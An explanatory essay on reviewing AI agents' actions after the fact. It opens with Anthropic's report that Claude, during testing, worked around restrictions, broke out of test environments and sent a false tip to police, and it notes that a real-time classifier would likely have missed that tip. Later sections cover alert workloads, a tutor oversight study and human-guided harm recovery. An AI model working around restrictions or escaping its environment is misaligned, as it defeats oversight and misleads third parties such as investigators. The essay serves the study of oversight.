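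Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. In the police case, it thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change.

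The tip did little harm because it went to spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records. Anthropic's review played no part in limiting the harm, because the company didn't discover the tip until late September. If the tip had reached a detective in July, the detective would already have wasted time on it.

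After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the testing process that had produced it and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is changing how it trains its models, and says it has notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

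Anthropic also built new tools that blocked every case in the report when it tested them. This is a useful minimum, but the company already knew about those cases, so the test doesn't show how well the tools would handle a new kind of mistake. Outsiders also can't work out how common the behaviour is because, as Rijo points out, the company didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification. The fourth break-in supports his argument, since Anthropic found it only while preparing material for an outsider.

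### Monitoring agents as they work

A company can shorten the wait for review by checking records as they come in. An AI model could read each agent session soon after it ends and alert staff to suspicious ones. Staff would then investigate and decide what to do. The commands in the session would already have run, but any harm would have had less time to grow.

The more alerts reviewers get, the less carefully they can investigate each one. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 sessions a week and a monitor flags 0.1% of them. At 20 minutes each, the 100 alerts take about 33 hours, or most of one person's working week. If the company lowers the monitor's threshold and it flags 0.5%, the same person has only four minutes for each alert, and reviewing after the fact no longer avoids time pressure.

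Findings from old records can also help a company stop later actions in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over transcripts of recent tests to look for cases where Claude had escaped its testing environment or found a mistake in the set-up. The company also deployed a classifier that watches for such attempts as they happen. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

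But the classifier would probably have let the false tip through, because Claude was supposed to be on the web and was using an ordinary form.

### Attention without a deadline

People can find it hard to pay attention even when they have plenty of time. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, and each had to give feedback on at least five a week. If every student had one conversation a week and no two tutors chose the same one, that minimum would cover about a quarter of the conversations.

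The tutors thought the workload was manageable and had considerable freedom over how to do it, but they called the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". One eventually didn't want to read any more. Most also couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. It didn't change the assistant for the first two months, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before it affected students. In week nine, the researchers used the feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly to get shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

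The researchers also changed the tutors' screens. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students and receive comments on their feedback. They liked filtering and sharing, and all but one reported feeling more capable afterwards. But they still found the work repetitive and remained unsure whether their feedback mattered.

Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so the study can't show that boredom made them less accurate. The findings do suggest that tutors could also make errors because they had no clear shared goal for the assistant. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Giving tutors more time per conversation wouldn't fix that, but having them discuss a few examples together might.

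Tutors used the filter to find the most interesting conversations, which makes the job more bearable, but the sample is no longer random. If the assistant makes most of its mistakes in short, dull exchanges, s could be close to zero for those exchanges. A course could let tutors choose some of their conversations and assign the rest at random.

Organisations should probably also tell reviewers what happened to their findings. For an engineer who reads agents' logs, this could be as simple as a note saying that the company has withdrawn a permission because of a problem the engineer reported.

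### Repairing the damage

A reviewer who finds a harmful action still has to repair the damage, and there may be several ways to try. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, give the example of an agent that installs a software update without knowing that attackers have tampered with it. The computer then joins an attack on other machines. The agent could disconnect it from the network and stop the malicious program, restore everything from a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. The quickest option may not fully remove the threat, and the most thorough could destroy recent work.

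To find out what people want from a repair, the researchers wrote short descriptions of such accidents with the help of a language model and had a model propose recovery plans. People compared 1,130 pairs of plans and tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted fixes, even if these were less thorough or did less to prevent the problem from happening again.

That preference makes sense while the harm is still growing, but not for the whole repair, since after-the-fact review is most valuable when it prevents the next accident. An organisation could first have a person or an automatic rule take a quick step that is easy to reverse, such as disconnecting the computer or suspending the agent's access. People could then take their time choosing a permanent fix, in effect carrying out a held review of the repair plan.

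A second opinion would be useful at that stage, because people often disagree about repairs. Two people rated each of 130 pairs of plans, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the choices were evenly split between the two plans, the raters would agree about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in priorities, though some raters may also have found it hard to judge the plans from a written description.

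The researchers trained a model on these judgments and used it to pick the best of several plans that an agent proposed. They tested it on 50 tasks, such as recovering files, dealing with exposed personal data and stopping malicious programs. Human evaluators rated the resulting repairs 120 Elo points higher than the unaided agent's, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. They rated them 45 points higher than those of an agent that chose plans using a written list of criteria, which corresponds to winning about 56%.

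All of this assumes that somebody has noticed the harm. The researchers left detection out to concentrate on recovery, but a late discovery can rule out the best repairs. Restoring a backup from the previous night is easy the next morning. After 72 days, the company may have deleted that backup, and even if it still exists, restoring it would also erase ten weeks of legitimate work.

### A proof that could wait

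Some outputs do very little damage while they wait for review. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

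At the 200 lines an hour that Kemerer and Paulk recommend for code, one person would need 85,000 hours to read the proof, or more than 40 years of full-time work. The computer checks every line, so s is 100%, and its accuracy doesn't drop as it goes on. People mainly have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. This involves far less text, so they can take as long as they like.

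This was technically after-the-fact review, since the proof was already public. But a proof has practical effects only when people rely on it, and mathematicians could wait for the checks. If the checks had found a mistake after a year, those who waited would have lost very little, while anyone who had built on the proof would have had to revisit their own work.
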